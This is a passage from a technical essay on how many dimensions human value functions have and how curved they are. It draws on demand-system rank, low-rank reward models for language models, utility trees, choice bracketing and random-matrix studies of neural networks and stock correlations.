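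Psychologists have also looked for the circle within individuals. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, they placed people and values on the same plane, with each person closest to the values they rated as most important. A clear circle appeared in every sample, and the plane represented most individuals well. This comes closer to describing one person's values than correlations across people do, but the ratings measure the importance of each value, not its curvature. In logarithmic utility, importance determines curvature, since a category with weight aᵢ has curvature 1/aᵢ in money units. That link depends on the logarithmic form, and we cannot tell from importance ratings whether people's utility has that form.

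Conflicts between opposite values need not involve cross-partials either. A person may find it hard to seek both excitement and security because few activities offer both. This is a limit on the available options, and it can exist even when the person's utility is separable.

### The rank of demand systems

Economists have studied a different kind of dimension in household spending. An Engel curve shows how spending on one good changes as a household's total spending rises and prices stay the same. W. M. Gorman (1981) defined the rank of a set of Engel curves as the smallest number of functions of total spending whose weighted sums can produce all of them. In *The Rank of Demand Systems*, Lewbel (1991) extended the concept to all demand systems and tested it on American and British consumer surveys.

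The rank is usually small compared with the number of goods. In popular models such as the Almost Ideal Demand System, budget shares are linear in the logarithm of total spending, so the rank is at most two. Banks, Blundell and Lewbel (1997), in *Quadratic Engel Curves and Consumer Demand*, added the square of the logarithm, which allows a rank of three, and estimated the model on a large sample of British households. They found that models without this term seriously distorted estimates of who loses most from a tax increase.

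*Preference heterogeneity and the rank of demand systems* (1999) reaches a similar number using the UK Family Expenditure Survey. It finds that differences in preferences between households raise the measured rank. Once the analysis separates the effects of household characteristics from the effect of total spending, a rank of three appears adequate in all samples.

Some of the evidence for a rank of three reflects the models economists used. As Lewbel (2000) explains, Gorman proved that a polynomial demand system derived from utility cannot have a rank above three. Tests that assumed such a system could not have found a fourth dimension, and Lewbel proposed a class of models that allows one. His 1991 nonparametric test does not require polynomial Engel curves.

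Even a perfect measurement of the rank of demand would not reveal the rank of the Hessian. Under logarithmic utility, the share of its budget that a household spends on each category does not change with income. All the Engel curves are therefore multiples of total spending, and the rank of demand is one. Yet U is curved in all hundred dimensions, and its κ on the budget plane was about 85 in money units.

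A change in income moves demand in only one direction at a time. At the optimum, the slopes of U are proportional to the prices p, so a small rise in total spending moves demand in the direction A⁻¹p. The rank is the number of dimensions these movements cover as households become richer. To learn about the other directions, economists need changes in relative prices. Banks and colleagues make this distinction, noting that the older models allowed flexible responses to prices but restricted how budget shares varied with total spending.

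### Reward models with a few shared bases

Developers of language models collect large amounts of preference data by showing people two responses and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response i to response j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

A standard reward model uses one set of scores for everybody. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each user a weighted sum of a few basis scores that all users share. If P is a table with a row of scores for each user, the method assumes P = WR, where W contains the users' weights and R contains the basis scores. Each user's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. Once the system has learned the basis scores, it has to learn only a few weights for each new user.

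*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies this method to simulated annotators. Freedman describes the method as based on the observation that a low-dimensional subspace can capture the diversity of preferences in a population, and cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights.

Later tests have weakened the empirical case. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. Correcting this lowered LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent. Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated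 that the same error had affected the published accuracies.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested LoRe and their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, on two real datasets. Their method allows negative weights and splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, which covers five countries, and 1,029 of the 1,500 people in PRISM, which covers 75 countries. The Community Alignment users had a median of 225 comparisons each, and the PRISM users had much less data per person. The table also includes a pooled model from *PEBS* (2026), which adapted a seven-billion-parameter language model to the comparisons of all PRISM users, without dividing them into bases.

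| Model | Dataset | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | Community Alignment | 64.0% |
| LoRe, 5 to 20 bases | Community Alignment | about 60.8% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, 5 to 20 bases | Community Alignment | about 67.0% |
| Pretrained reward model | PRISM | 59.0% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, shared part only | PRISM | 63.3% |
| Pooled model in *PEBS* | PRISM, different test users | 64.0% |

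The two best PRISM figures come from different underlying models and different tests, so the gap between them means little. The number of bases is more relevant to effective dimension, and it made almost no difference. On Community Alignment, Reward Basis Decomposition did about equally well with one basis and with twenty. Removing every personal term changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal terms also didn't help with new users, even after fifty comparisons from each.

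The method can detect personal differences when they are large. In an artificial population of 60 users with opposing tastes, predictions based on a user's own fitted direction were right 91 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for a single direction fitted to everybody. Accuracy stopped improving at about four bases. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real users may have weaker differences, or differences that the model represents in another way. The real datasets therefore show only that this method found no reliable personal directions, not that people differ along a few.

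Even if low-rank models predicted individual preferences perfectly, the number of bases would not be the rank of a Hessian. In Reward Basis Decomposition, a user's score is a linear function of a response's embedding, the list of 4,096 numbers by which the language model represents the text, so the score has no curvature. Bose and colleagues describe an alternative that gives each user an ideal point and scores responses by their squared distance from it in a learned space. That score has curvature, but the formula makes it the same in every direction of the space. Neither model estimates how curvature varies between directions.

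The shared direction also shows that good predictions may reveal little about slopes. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. Scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. But the angle between them was about 68 degrees. The comparisons barely constrain many directions in the embedding, as in what physicists call sloppy models. A planner that could move freely through the embedding would end up in very different places depending on which of the two directions it followed.

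### Named dimensions within one person

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) comes closer to studying individuals, because it fits a separate preference model to each participant. It starts from the idea that a few factors drive most everyday choices in a given domain. A language model generates reasons for choosing each of many options, condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films, and scores the options on each. The method then finds the matching directions in a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

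In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting each person's model to the named dimensions gave better predictions than restricting it to random directions. Pulling a less restricted model towards the named dimensions also improved its predictions of choices not used to fit it.

This is evidence that a few named factors help predict a person's choices, but not that the person is indifferent to everything else. When data are scarce, a simple model can predict better than a complex one that is closer to the truth, because the simple model has fewer numbers to estimate. The named dimensions covered only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6 per cent for responses from language models, so the options differed in many ways that those dimensions left out. Each participant's utility was linear in the embedding,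 so the experiments measured slopes and not curvature.

### A population that differs in two directions

A constructed example shows why differences between people cannot reveal the curvature within a person. Let person j have the value function

Uⱼ(x) = −½(x − cⱼ)ᵀA(x − cⱼ)

where x has a hundred dimensions, A is the same for everyone and all its eigenvalues are positive. Only the ideal points cⱼ differ, and they differ along two directions, v and w:

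cⱼ = c + sⱼv + tⱼw

A survey that asked people for their ideal outcomes would find exactly two components. Expanding Uⱼ gives

Uⱼ(x) = [−½xᵀAx + cᵀAx] + sⱼvᵀAx + tⱼwᵀAx + constant

The constant does not affect comparisons, so everyone's value function can be treated as a weighted sum of the same three functions of x, and a reward model with three bases would fit everyone perfectly. This is true even with LoRe's rule that weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, because the three bases can be the value functions of three imaginary people whose ideal points form a triangle around everyone else's.

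Yet each person's value function curves in all hundred dimensions. κ is 1 if A is the identity and about 216,000 if A is a typical draw from the square Wishart model. In both cases, the survey would yield two components and the reward model would require three bases.

Conversely, a population's value functions can require many shared bases even when each person's Hessian has low rank. Suppose each person cares about a single combination of the hundred quantities, so that Uⱼ = −½(bⱼ·x)², and each bⱼ points in a different random direction. Every Hessian then has rank one, but writing all these value functions as sums of shared bases would take up to 5,050 bases, one for each pair of quantities plus one for each quantity alone.

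When people's choices vary along only a few components, those components can even be the soft (low-curvature) directions of their values rather than the stiff (high-curvature) ones. Suppose that everyone has the same values, with curvature 1 in 95 directions and 0.01 in five, and that people choose imperfectly, with random gradient errors of the same typical size in every direction. These errors shift choices a hundred times as far in the five soft directions, which therefore account for 99.8 per cent of the variance in what people choose. An analyst would find five components, although the participation ratio of the curvature matrix is 95.

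### What the evidence supports

Low-dimensional differences between people would still help a planner estimate their Hessians. If each person's value function is a weighted sum of a few shared basis functions, then their Hessian at a given x is the sum of the basis functions' Hessians with the same weights. Researchers could pool data from thousands of people to estimate those few matrices instead of starting again with each person.

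Differences confined to a few directions would also limit the harm from treating everyone alike. In the example with two directions, suppose a planner gives each person the average person's best outcome. The step from person j's ideal point to that outcome lies in the plane of v and w, so the loss depends only on the curvature of U within that plane. But this limit applies only to errors about how people differ. If the proxy misses something that everyone cares about equally, such as clean air, that error appears in every person's proxy, and a study of differences between people cannot detect it.

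In the published findings, many measured traits and value ratings vary together across people, and demand responds to total spending in a simple way. Neither finding establishes that an individual's A has a few large eigenvalues and many that are nearly zero.

Direct evidence would require measuring one person's trade-offs in many directions. Suppose the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with U as the score, and an experimenter offers a choice between the person's best outcome and one a step h away in a direction with curvature λ. The scores differ by ½λh². The table gives the number of comparisons needed for the expected preference for the best outcome to be two standard errors from an even split.

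| Curvature λ | Step h | Chance of choosing the best outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62.2% | about 67 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 50.1% | about 640,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 62.2% | about 67 |

No practical experiment can detect soft directions with small steps, so the experimenter has to use steps as large as those a planner might take. The person is also unlikely to be exactly at their best outcome, so the experimenter has to take steps in opposite directions and add the two changes in score, which cancels the slope of U.

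If A has rank five in a hundred dimensions, 490 numbers determine it, instead of the 5,050 needed at full rank. That is still more than the 225 comparisons that the median user in the Community Alignment sample made, and each comparison provides only a little information.

Testing whether the supposedly flat directions are flat enough is much easier than measuring each one. The experimenter can change everything the person supposedly does not care about at once, by the full feasible amount, and ask whether the person minds. Suppose that 95 such directions each have a curvature of 0.0001 and a range of 10. Moving the full range in one direction lowers the value by 0.005, which would take about 640,000 comparisons to detect. Moving the full range in all 95 lowers it by 0.475, which would take about 74. The experimenter should repeat the test with different random combinations of increases and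 decreases, because one combination might happen to lie in a flat direction even if others do not.

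## Hierarchical and modular preferences

The third structured alternative keeps every value dimension and allows strong interactions, but confines most of them to groups. Someone's choice between bread and rice may depend a lot on whether there is butter in the fridge and hardly at all on the coats in the wardrobe. Economists write such preferences as a utility tree:

U(x) = F(v₁(x₁), …, v_G(x_G))

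Here x_g lists the amounts of the goods in group g, the branch function v_g assigns them a score, and F combines the G scores. Strotz gave food and clothing as examples of branches in *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree* (1957). According to *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975), Leontief and Sono independently developed the underlying idea, and Strotz and Gorman revived it to explain how households budget.

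Goods can form a branch if the rate at which a person would swap one for another does not depend on anything outside the branch. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example that fails this test. A commuter with ten gallons of petrol prefers a car to a bicycle, but without petrol prefers the bicycle. Cars and bicycles therefore cannot form a branch that leaves out petrol, even though both are means of transport.

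A tree can have groups within groups, and some goods can stay outside every group, in what Gorman called free sectors.

### Budgeting in two stages

Strotz described a household that first divides its income among the branches and then spends each allotment without looking at the other branches. Blackorby and colleagues point out that these two stages are separate ideas. The second stage follows from the tree structure, because the best way to spend a given food budget depends only on the prices of foods. The first stage still requires every price, unless preferences meet further conditions that allow an index such as "the price of food" to replace the prices of individual foods. A planner who faces modular values can therefore work on each group separately once the group totals are right, but may need detailed knowledge of every group to set those totals.

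A utility tree restricts demand less than additivity does. Under additivity, a higher petrol price changes demand for other goods in proportion to their income elasticities. Under a tree, this proportionality holds only among goods in the same branch, such as bread and steak. The higher petrol price changes the food budget, and demand for bread and steak responds as it would to any other change in that budget. In *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, Uzawa and Goldman (1964) characterised three kinds of separability through compensated price responses, so they can be tested on demand data.

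### The Hessian of a tree

Let F_g be the derivative of F with respect to v_g. The marginal value of good i in group g is then F_g × ∂v_g/∂xᵢ. Differentiating again gives one term from the change in the slope of v_g and another from the change in F_g:

Hessian of U = blockdiag(F_g × Hessian of v_g) + J H Jᵀ

The first term has a block for each group and zeros elsewhere. In the second term, H is the G-by-G Hessian of F. J has one column per group, which contains the slopes of v_g with respect to that group's goods and zeros for all other goods.

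All the interactions between groups come from the second term. With a thousand value dimensions in a hundred groups of ten, 495,000 of the 499,500 pairs are in different groups. A random-matrix null model would draw each of those cross-partials separately, but in a tree they all follow from the thousand slopes in J and the 4,950 off-diagonal entries of H. Because the second term has rank at most G, it can push at most G of the n eigenvalues outside the range that the blocks alone would give.

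On a linear budget, the loss also separates, to second order, into the loss from dividing the budget badly between groups plus the loss from spending each group's share badly. At the optimum, the slopes of v_g are proportional to the prices in group g, so a swap that leaves the group's total spending unchanged has no effect through the second term. Any small feasible step splits into a change in the group totals, with each new total spent optimally, and a set of swaps within groups. The cross terms between these two parts are zero.

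### Adding more modules

In the simplest tree, F is a sum, which Blackorby and colleagues call strong separability. H is then zero, each group is an independent module, and A is block-diagonal. The eigenvalues of A are those of all the modules combined, so κ is the largest of these divided by the smallest. Adding another module of the same kind leaves κ unchanged.

Suppose that each module has ten dimensions, each dimension's own curvature is 1, and every pair of dimensions within a module has an entry of 0.3 in A. Each module then has nine eigenvalues of 0.7, which correspond to swaps within the module, and one of 3.7, which corresponds to increasing everything in the module together. κ is therefore 3.7/0.7, or about 5.3, regardless of how many modules the person has.

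If every pair of dimensions in different modules has an entry of 0.02, a tenth of the size that Barten regarded as small, within-module swaps keep their curvature of 0.7 and exchanges between whole modules have a curvature of 3.5. The curvature in the direction of more of everything at once becomes 3.7 + 0.02(n − 10), which rises without limit as n grows. If the entries are −0.02 instead, the curvature in that direction falls as n grows, until U no longer has a strict maximum.

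| Entry between modules | κ at n = 100 | κ at n = 190 | κ at n = 1,000 | κ on a budget plane with equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.02 (substitutes) | 7.9 | 10.4 | 33.6 | 5.0 |
| −0.02 (complements) | 5.6 | 39 | no maximum | 5.6 |

Enough weak interactions between modules can therefore dominate κ. In the middle row, however, all the growth comes from one stiff direction. The average multiplier is 1.31 at both n = 100 and n = 1,000, so typical losses from gradient errors do not grow.

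A deeper hierarchy can keep κ bounded even when every pair of values interacts. Suppose ten modules form a larger group, ten of those groups form a larger one, and so on, with interactions fifteen times weaker at each level, falling from 0.3 within a module to 0.02 within a group of a hundred and 0.0013 within a group of a thousand. Each value has ten times as many partners at each level as at the one below, so each level adds two-thirds as much to the largest eigenvalue as the one below. κ is then 9.6 at n = 1,000 and never exceeds 13. If interactions weakened only tenfold at each level, κ would grow with the logarithm of n.

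All these figures assume that the modules resemble one another. One module containing the seaside and mountain holidays would raise κ to at least 100 in any of these cases. Modularity also does little to keep κ low if each module is drawn from an ill-conditioned ensemble. If ten random considerations determine the curvature of each module of ten values, as in the square Wishart model, some modules will be nearly flat in one direction, and the flattest is likely to be flatter when there are more modules. With a hundred such modules, the median κ is roughly 10 million, not far below the 13.5 million for a single square Wishart matrix with a thousand dimensions.

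### Why the sign of interactions matters

The effect of sign is clearest without modules, in the earlier example where every off-diagonal entry of A equals c. With mutual substitutes (c = 0.05), κ was 53.6 at n = 1,000. With mutual complements (c = −0.05), the value function lost its strict maximum at n = 21.

These two cases have very different consequences for a planner with a slightly wrong proxy. With c = 0.05, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.95 at every n, so a gradient error causes at most about 1.05 times the loss it would cause under even curvature. With c = −0.05 and n = 20, κ is only 21, but the smallest eigenvalue is 0.05, so an error that overstates the marginal value of everything equally causes twenty times the loss it would cause under even curvature.

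A budget with equal prices removes this soft direction, but prices will usually be unequal in the units that make all own curvatures equal. A person can then gain units of many cheap goods by giving up a few expensive ones, which is partly a move towards more of everything. If the standard deviation of prices is half their mean, a fifth of that direction's squared length remains in the budget plane. With c = 0.05 and n = 1,000, κ on the plane is then 11.5, compared with 1 under equal prices. With c = −0.05, the budget only delays the problem of complements, because the maximum still disappears at n = 105.

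### Sparse interactions and hubs

κ can stay small even when values do not fall into neat groups. If each value interacts with at most k others, with strength at most c, and kc is below 1, then Gershgorin's theorem implies that κ is at most (1 + kc)/(1 − kc) for any n.

How closely κ approaches this limit depends on which values interact. If each value interacts with four others at a strength of 0.2, the limit is 9. κ is 2.25 if the values form groups of five mutual substitutes, and 6 if they form groups of five mutual complements. If the values lie on a large grid and each interacts with its four neighbours, κ approaches 9 whichever sign the interactions have, because the grid has both a very stiff direction and a very soft one.

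The bound does not help when there is a hub, a single value that interacts with many others. Suppose the hub interacts with each of the other n − 1 values at strength c, and those values do not interact with each other. The average number of partners is below two, yet the extreme eigenvalues are 1 ± c√(n − 1), whatever the sign of c. With c = 0.1, κ is 5.7 at n = 50 and 19 at n = 82, and at n = 101 the maximum is no longer strict.

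However, this calculation holds the hub's own curvature at 1 while adding more partners. If U is a sum of concave terms, each involving the hub and one other value, every new term also adds to the hub's own curvature. If, for example, each term has curvature 1 in both the hub and the other value, and an interaction of 0.5, then κ is 3 at every n in units that make all the own curvatures equal. In the original units, κ is about 133 at n = 100 because the hub has become a stiff direction. The softest direction still has a curvature of about 0.75, so the growth of κ again does little harm to a planner with gradient errors.

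Time, money and health are obvious candidates for hubs because they affect almost everything else a person values. Money links all the groups through the budget, which the projection onto the budget plane already accounts for. The fixed number of hours in a week links them in a similar way. This second constraint removes one more feasible direction, which cannot increase κ for a given error metric, but it complicates two-stage budgeting because each branch needs an allotment of hours as well as money.

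Health can change how much people value other things, as Finkelstein and her colleagues found for consumption as a whole. If illness lowers the value of every kind of consumption by the same percentage, people would still trade one kind for another at the same rates, so consumption can still be a branch. But if illness makes travel less enjoyable and domestic help more useful, travel and domestic help cannot belong to a branch that leaves out health. Tiredness and loneliness may have similar effects. A realistic tree might therefore have many distinct branches and a few important values that interact with goods in all of them, and the strength of those interactions could affect κ more than everything inside the branches.

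### The S-branch tree

Estimating a tree from spending data requires a specific formula. In *The S-Branch Utility Tree*, Heien and Brown (1972) generalised the linear expenditure system, the additive model that had performed badly on British data. Their model groups goods into S branches and is more flexible within each. Unlike the linear expenditure system, it permits complements and does not restrict own-price elasticities, and it needs few extra parameters. They applied it to American food spending and concluded that the linear expenditure system would have misrepresented those data.

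Deaton criticized the S-branch tree in an appendix to *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences*. He pointed out that it is still additive between branches, so his objections to additivity apply to how it treats broad groups of goods. Within branches, it replaces the single proportional link between price and income elasticities with a separate one for each branch. He expected this to fit better than the linear expenditure system but thought the new restrictions just as implausible. He also noted that complements can occur only if all the goods in a branch are complementary to one another.

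This last restriction follows from the structure of the Hessian. In the additive form of the S-branch function, each branch contributes a diagonal matrix plus one common factor, as in the module of ten above. All cross-partials within a branch therefore have the same sign. If bread, butter and rolls are in one branch, for example, bread's cross-partial with butter must have the same sign as its cross-partial with rolls.

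Blackorby, Russell and Boyce (1978), in *Estimation of Demand Systems Generated by the Gorman Polar Form*, also rejected the S-branch tree, using a likelihood ratio test against a more general system that includes it as a special case. This result counts against only one formula for a tree, so a tree with more flexible branches could still be right. The interactions inside each branch would then have to be estimated, and κ depends on those too.

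### Computational limits on choice

Another argument for sparse interactions is based on how hard it is to make many choices at once. A hundred yes-or-no decisions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A person can settle the decisions one by one if they do not interact, but there may be no practical way to find the best combination if they all do.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, makes this precise for choices between lotteries. He calls a choice rule tractable if some algorithm can carry it out in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. He then asks which utility functions a person could maximise in expectation with a tractable rule.

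The proof relies on a logic puzzle called MAX 2-SAT. Given a list of statements such as "A is true or B is false", the task is to assign true or false to each letter so that as many statements as possible hold. No one knows a fast method that works for every list, and none exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

Camara turns each letter into a choice between two lottery tickets, one for "true" and one for "false". He assigns each statement to one of several equally likely events, and a ticket pays one unit in every event whose statement it makes true. If someone can use only one unit, their utility U is the largest of the payouts, and their expected utility is the share of statements that hold. Choosing the best set of tickets would solve the puzzle, so no tractable rule can always do it. By adjusting the payouts, Camara extends this argument to every utility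 function that treats the dimensions as interchangeable but is not additively separable. For example, an investor who cares only about total income can tractably maximise expected utility only if they are risk-neutral.

When the dimensions are not interchangeable, some interactions are compatible with tractable choice. The interactions can be represented by a graph with a point for each value dimension and a line between two points unless their cross-partial is zero everywhere. This graph can be simplified by deleting points and merging points that share a line. Its Hadwiger number is the number of points in the largest graph that can be reached this way in which every pair of points shares a line. Under a stronger conjecture about computation, Camara shows that tractable choice requires this number to grow no faster than the logarithm of n.

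Two of Camara's examples correspond to structures discussed above. In one, a shopper considers breakfast foods together, raw meats together and fruits together, but ignores interactions between these groups. In the other, a person's choice of where to live affects how much they value petrol, snow boots and swimsuits, which do not otherwise interact. This person can work out the best purchases for each possible home and then compare the homes. Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing.

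His result restricts which entries of A can be nonzero, but not their size. It limits the average number of partners per value, but a hub can still have n − 1 partners, and two goods can be such close substitutes that κ is 100. Even additively separable utility allows any spread of own curvatures. Tractable choice therefore rules out a dense random matrix as a description of revealed preferences in large problems, but it does not limit κ.

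The argument also depends on the type of choice. In *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, an earlier version of the paper, Camara (2020) notes that Echenique and colleagues had found tractability "toothless" in the standard model of a consumer with a budget, where any behaviour that some utility function can explain can also be explained by a tractable one. The restrictions apply to choice under risk, and only to rules that must work on every menu, however long, because a person could memorise the best answer to any particular menu.

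### Modular choices without modular values

Experiments support the idea that people simplify their choices in this way. Narrow choice bracketing means making each of several related decisions as if the others did not exist. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2023) tested for it in three experiments, which involved investing under risk, dividing money between people, and shopping for goods with a payoff set by the experimenters. Between 40 and 43 per cent of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing, and at most 15 per cent behaved consistently with considering all the decisions together. When Ellis and Freeman allowed for errors, narrow bracketing was the best-fitting model for about three-quarters of participants.

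The shopping experiment is the most informative about values, because the experimenters chose the payoff function and knew that the decisions interacted. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* reports that when a decision had only one part, 91 per cent of purchases maximised the payoff exactly. When a decision had two parts, purchases mostly fit narrow bracketing. The participants could evidently handle the payoff function, but they applied it to each part separately.

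This could mislead an observer. Suppose a shopper's payoff is the square root of the product of total apples and total oranges. In the first shop, apples cost one token and oranges two; in the second, the prices are reversed. The shopper has twelve tokens to spend in each. Treating each shop separately, they buy six apples and three oranges in the first and three apples and six oranges in the second, for a payoff of 9. Buying only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second would give a payoff of 12.

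Someone who saw only the purchases could explain them perfectly with a tree that has one branch per shop. Apples from different shops don't interact in that tree, but they are perfect substitutes in the shopper's actual payoff, so swapping one for the other is a flat direction. The observer would infer curvature in that direction and miss the strongest interaction in the problem.

The same problem may affect behaviour outside the laboratory. Camara's review includes studies that found signs of narrow framing among taxi drivers, eBay bidders, savers, households that receive food stamps and business school interviewers. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing* (Vorjohann, 2020) derives a model in which a narrow bracketer cannot process changes from a reference point in several dimensions at once, and so disregards interactions between outcomes. If that is right, asking people about small changes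 from their present situation would tend to understate the cross-partials of their values. *Separable joint choices* (2025) further detaches behaviour from values by defining separability as a pattern in choices, where what a person selects in some dimensions never depends on what they select in others. This definition does not require the person to have a utility function.

Camara also proves that it can be a mistake for people whose values interact widely to act as if those values did not interact. Suppose that someone's true objective is the square root of the sum of many quantities. Any tractable rule that maximises the expectation of some utility function will, on some menus, achieve a share of the best possible result that shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. A simple greedy rule settles the decisions in order, taking the earlier ones into account and assuming that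 the later ones will yield nothing. It always achieves at least half of the best result, but no continuous utility function can explain its choices.

The curvature matrix for this objective has rank one. Every pair of quantities interacts equally strongly, and every direction that leaves the total unchanged is flat. If such a person bracketed narrowly, an observer would infer a diagonal matrix. A planner who relied on these inferred values could be badly misled. In Camara's example, a person can eat only one piece of fruit before it spoils, and a coin toss decides which fruit tickets pay out. A ticket for one fruit on heads and a ticket for another on tails together guarantee a piece of fruit, while two tickets on heads give only an even chance of any. A person who brackets narrowly evaluates each ticket separately, so a proxy fitted to their choices would rate the two pairs equally, although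 the first is worth twice as much to them.

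## Testing a random-matrix null against a structured function

Researchers in other fields have computed whole spectra for large matrices similar in role to the curvature matrix A and compared them with random-matrix predictions. Their results give an idea of what structure looks like in a spectrum and show how easily measurement noise can be mistaken for randomness in the thing measured.

### Neural networks

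Training a neural network adjusts its parameters to minimize a loss function. A loss is a value function with the sign reversed, so its Hessian at the end of training is a curvature matrix. In small networks, a computer can calculate every entry without survey error.

Early theories of these Hessians were based on spin glasses, physical models of magnets whose atoms interact at random. The simplest models predict that the eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution, but measured spectra have a large cluster near zero and a few eigenvalues far above it. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, credits random-matrix models with reproducing this broad shape, partly by adding a few large eigenvalues by hand. But these models describe very large networks, and the same pattern appears in very small ones. The models also leave out further clusters between the outliers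 and zero.

Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, found that the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues in real networks do follow random-matrix statistics, although the overall distribution is not a semicircle. That agreement has little bearing on κ, which depends only on the two ends of the spectrum.

Network Hessians also have a pattern that a list of eigenvalues can hide. If we group the parameters by neuron or output class, most of the large entries lie in blocks along the diagonal. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this pattern for networks with random starting parameters. Relative to the diagonal blocks, the off-diagonal blocks shrink as 1/C in the output layer and as 1/√C in the hidden layer of a small network, where C is the number of classes. Dong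 and colleagues find the block pattern under both common loss functions, although earlier work had attributed it to the choice of loss.

The simplest model they study, a linear model with squared error, shows why a spectrum can mislead. The error has a separate term for each class, so parameters for different classes do not interact. Every class has the same diagonal block in the Hessian, the average of xxᵀ over the data points x. If the data are independent normal draws, each block is a Wishart matrix, and a histogram of the eigenvalues follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. Yet with a hundred classes, at least 99 per cent of the Hessian's entries are exactly zero. The repeated eigenvalues reveal this structure, since each occurs a hundred times, whereas the eigenvalues of a single random matrix repel one another.

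Arjevani traces the clusters in trained networks to repeated eigenvalues of this kind. Arjevani alters a network slightly until its Hessian is highly symmetric, which forces many eigenvalues to be equal or zero. Undoing the alteration spreads each group of equal eigenvalues into a cluster. In one family of networks trained to distinguish k groups of points, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues of the symmetric version stay away from zero. One of these values occurs k − 1 times and splits into k − 1 outliers, which would explain why earlier experiments found about as many outliers as classes.

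Human values could have symmetries too. If someone values leisure in the same way on each of five weekdays, and every pair of days interacts equally, four of the five eigenvalues are equal. Small differences between the days would make those four slightly unequal. But the large cluster of eigenvalues near zero in networks is partly due to redundant parameters, which can change without affecting what the network does, so it is no reason to expect people to be nearly indifferent to most of the things they list.

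### Stock prices

In a closer parallel from finance, an investor values a portfolio by its expected return minus a multiple of its variance. The curvature matrix of this value function is proportional to the covariance matrix of the returns, and also to their correlation matrix if we choose units in which every stock is equally volatile.

Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues (1999), in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, estimated the correlation matrix of S&P 500 stocks from daily price changes between 1991 and 1996. Their null was that the stocks are independent, which makes the true matrix the identity. Under this null, a matrix estimated from a finite number of days is a Wishart matrix with Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalues. Its randomness comes from sampling error, not from random interactions in the market.

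The largest eigenvalue was 25 times the null's upper limit. Its eigenvector had roughly equal weights on all the stocks, so it represented the market as a whole. Laloux and colleagues allowed for this and treated the variance of the remaining noise as an adjustable parameter. The Marchenko–Pastur law then fitted 94 per cent of the eigenvalues. The other 6 per cent accounted for 26 per cent of total volatility.

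In *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (2001), Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 American stocks and 6,448 half-hourly returns for each. Independent stocks would give estimated eigenvalues between 0.36 and 1.94, so an analyst who ignored sampling error would report a κ of more than 5 for a market whose true κ was 1. The largest eigenvalue in the data was about 50. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of stocks would produce an eigenvalue that large, just as mild substitution between a thousand values produced a κ of 54 in an earlier example.

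Plerou and colleagues also warn that a matching histogram does not prove that the bulk is random, so they tested the spacings between eigenvalues, which agreed with random-matrix theory. Several of the outlying eigenvectors corresponded to industries, and the two or three largest stayed stable from one period to the next. The bulk may still contain some structure. Drożdż, Kwapień and Oświęcimka (2007), in *Empirics versus RMT in financial cross-correlations*, found that longer series, which contain less noise, do not divide neatly into a market component, sectors and a random remainder. They describe a more hierarchical organisation.

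The curvature here comes mainly from how prices move together, not from the investor's tastes, so the market and sector components are not evidence about how people value health or friendship. The lesson about estimation still applies fully to human value functions. Sampling error produces a Marchenko–Pastur bulk in an estimated matrix, so finding one does not show that the true matrix is random.

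### Sloppy models

A systems biology model of a cell may have dozens of unknown reaction rates, which researchers adjust to fit experimental data. The Hessian of the misfit describes how much each combination of rates affects the fit. In a sloppy model, the eigenvalues of this Hessian are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, often over more than six powers of ten. Waterfall and colleagues contrast this pattern with random-matrix ensembles in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix* (2006). Gutenkunst and colleagues reported the sloppy pattern in all 17 systems biology models they examined in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007).

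If each new parameter adds an eigenvalue smaller than the last by a constant factor, κ grows exponentially with n. This happens when fitting a polynomial to a curve. With squared error averaged over t from 0 to 1, the Hessian entry for coefficients i and j is proportional to 1/(i + j − 1). This makes κ 524 for three coefficients, about 480,000 for five and 1.6 × 10¹³ for ten. The square Wishart model, the worst-conditioned of the concave random models, gives only about 2,200 at n = 10. The polynomial's κ is so large because terms like t⁸ and t⁹ have almost the same shape between 0 and 1, so more of one can offset less of the other.

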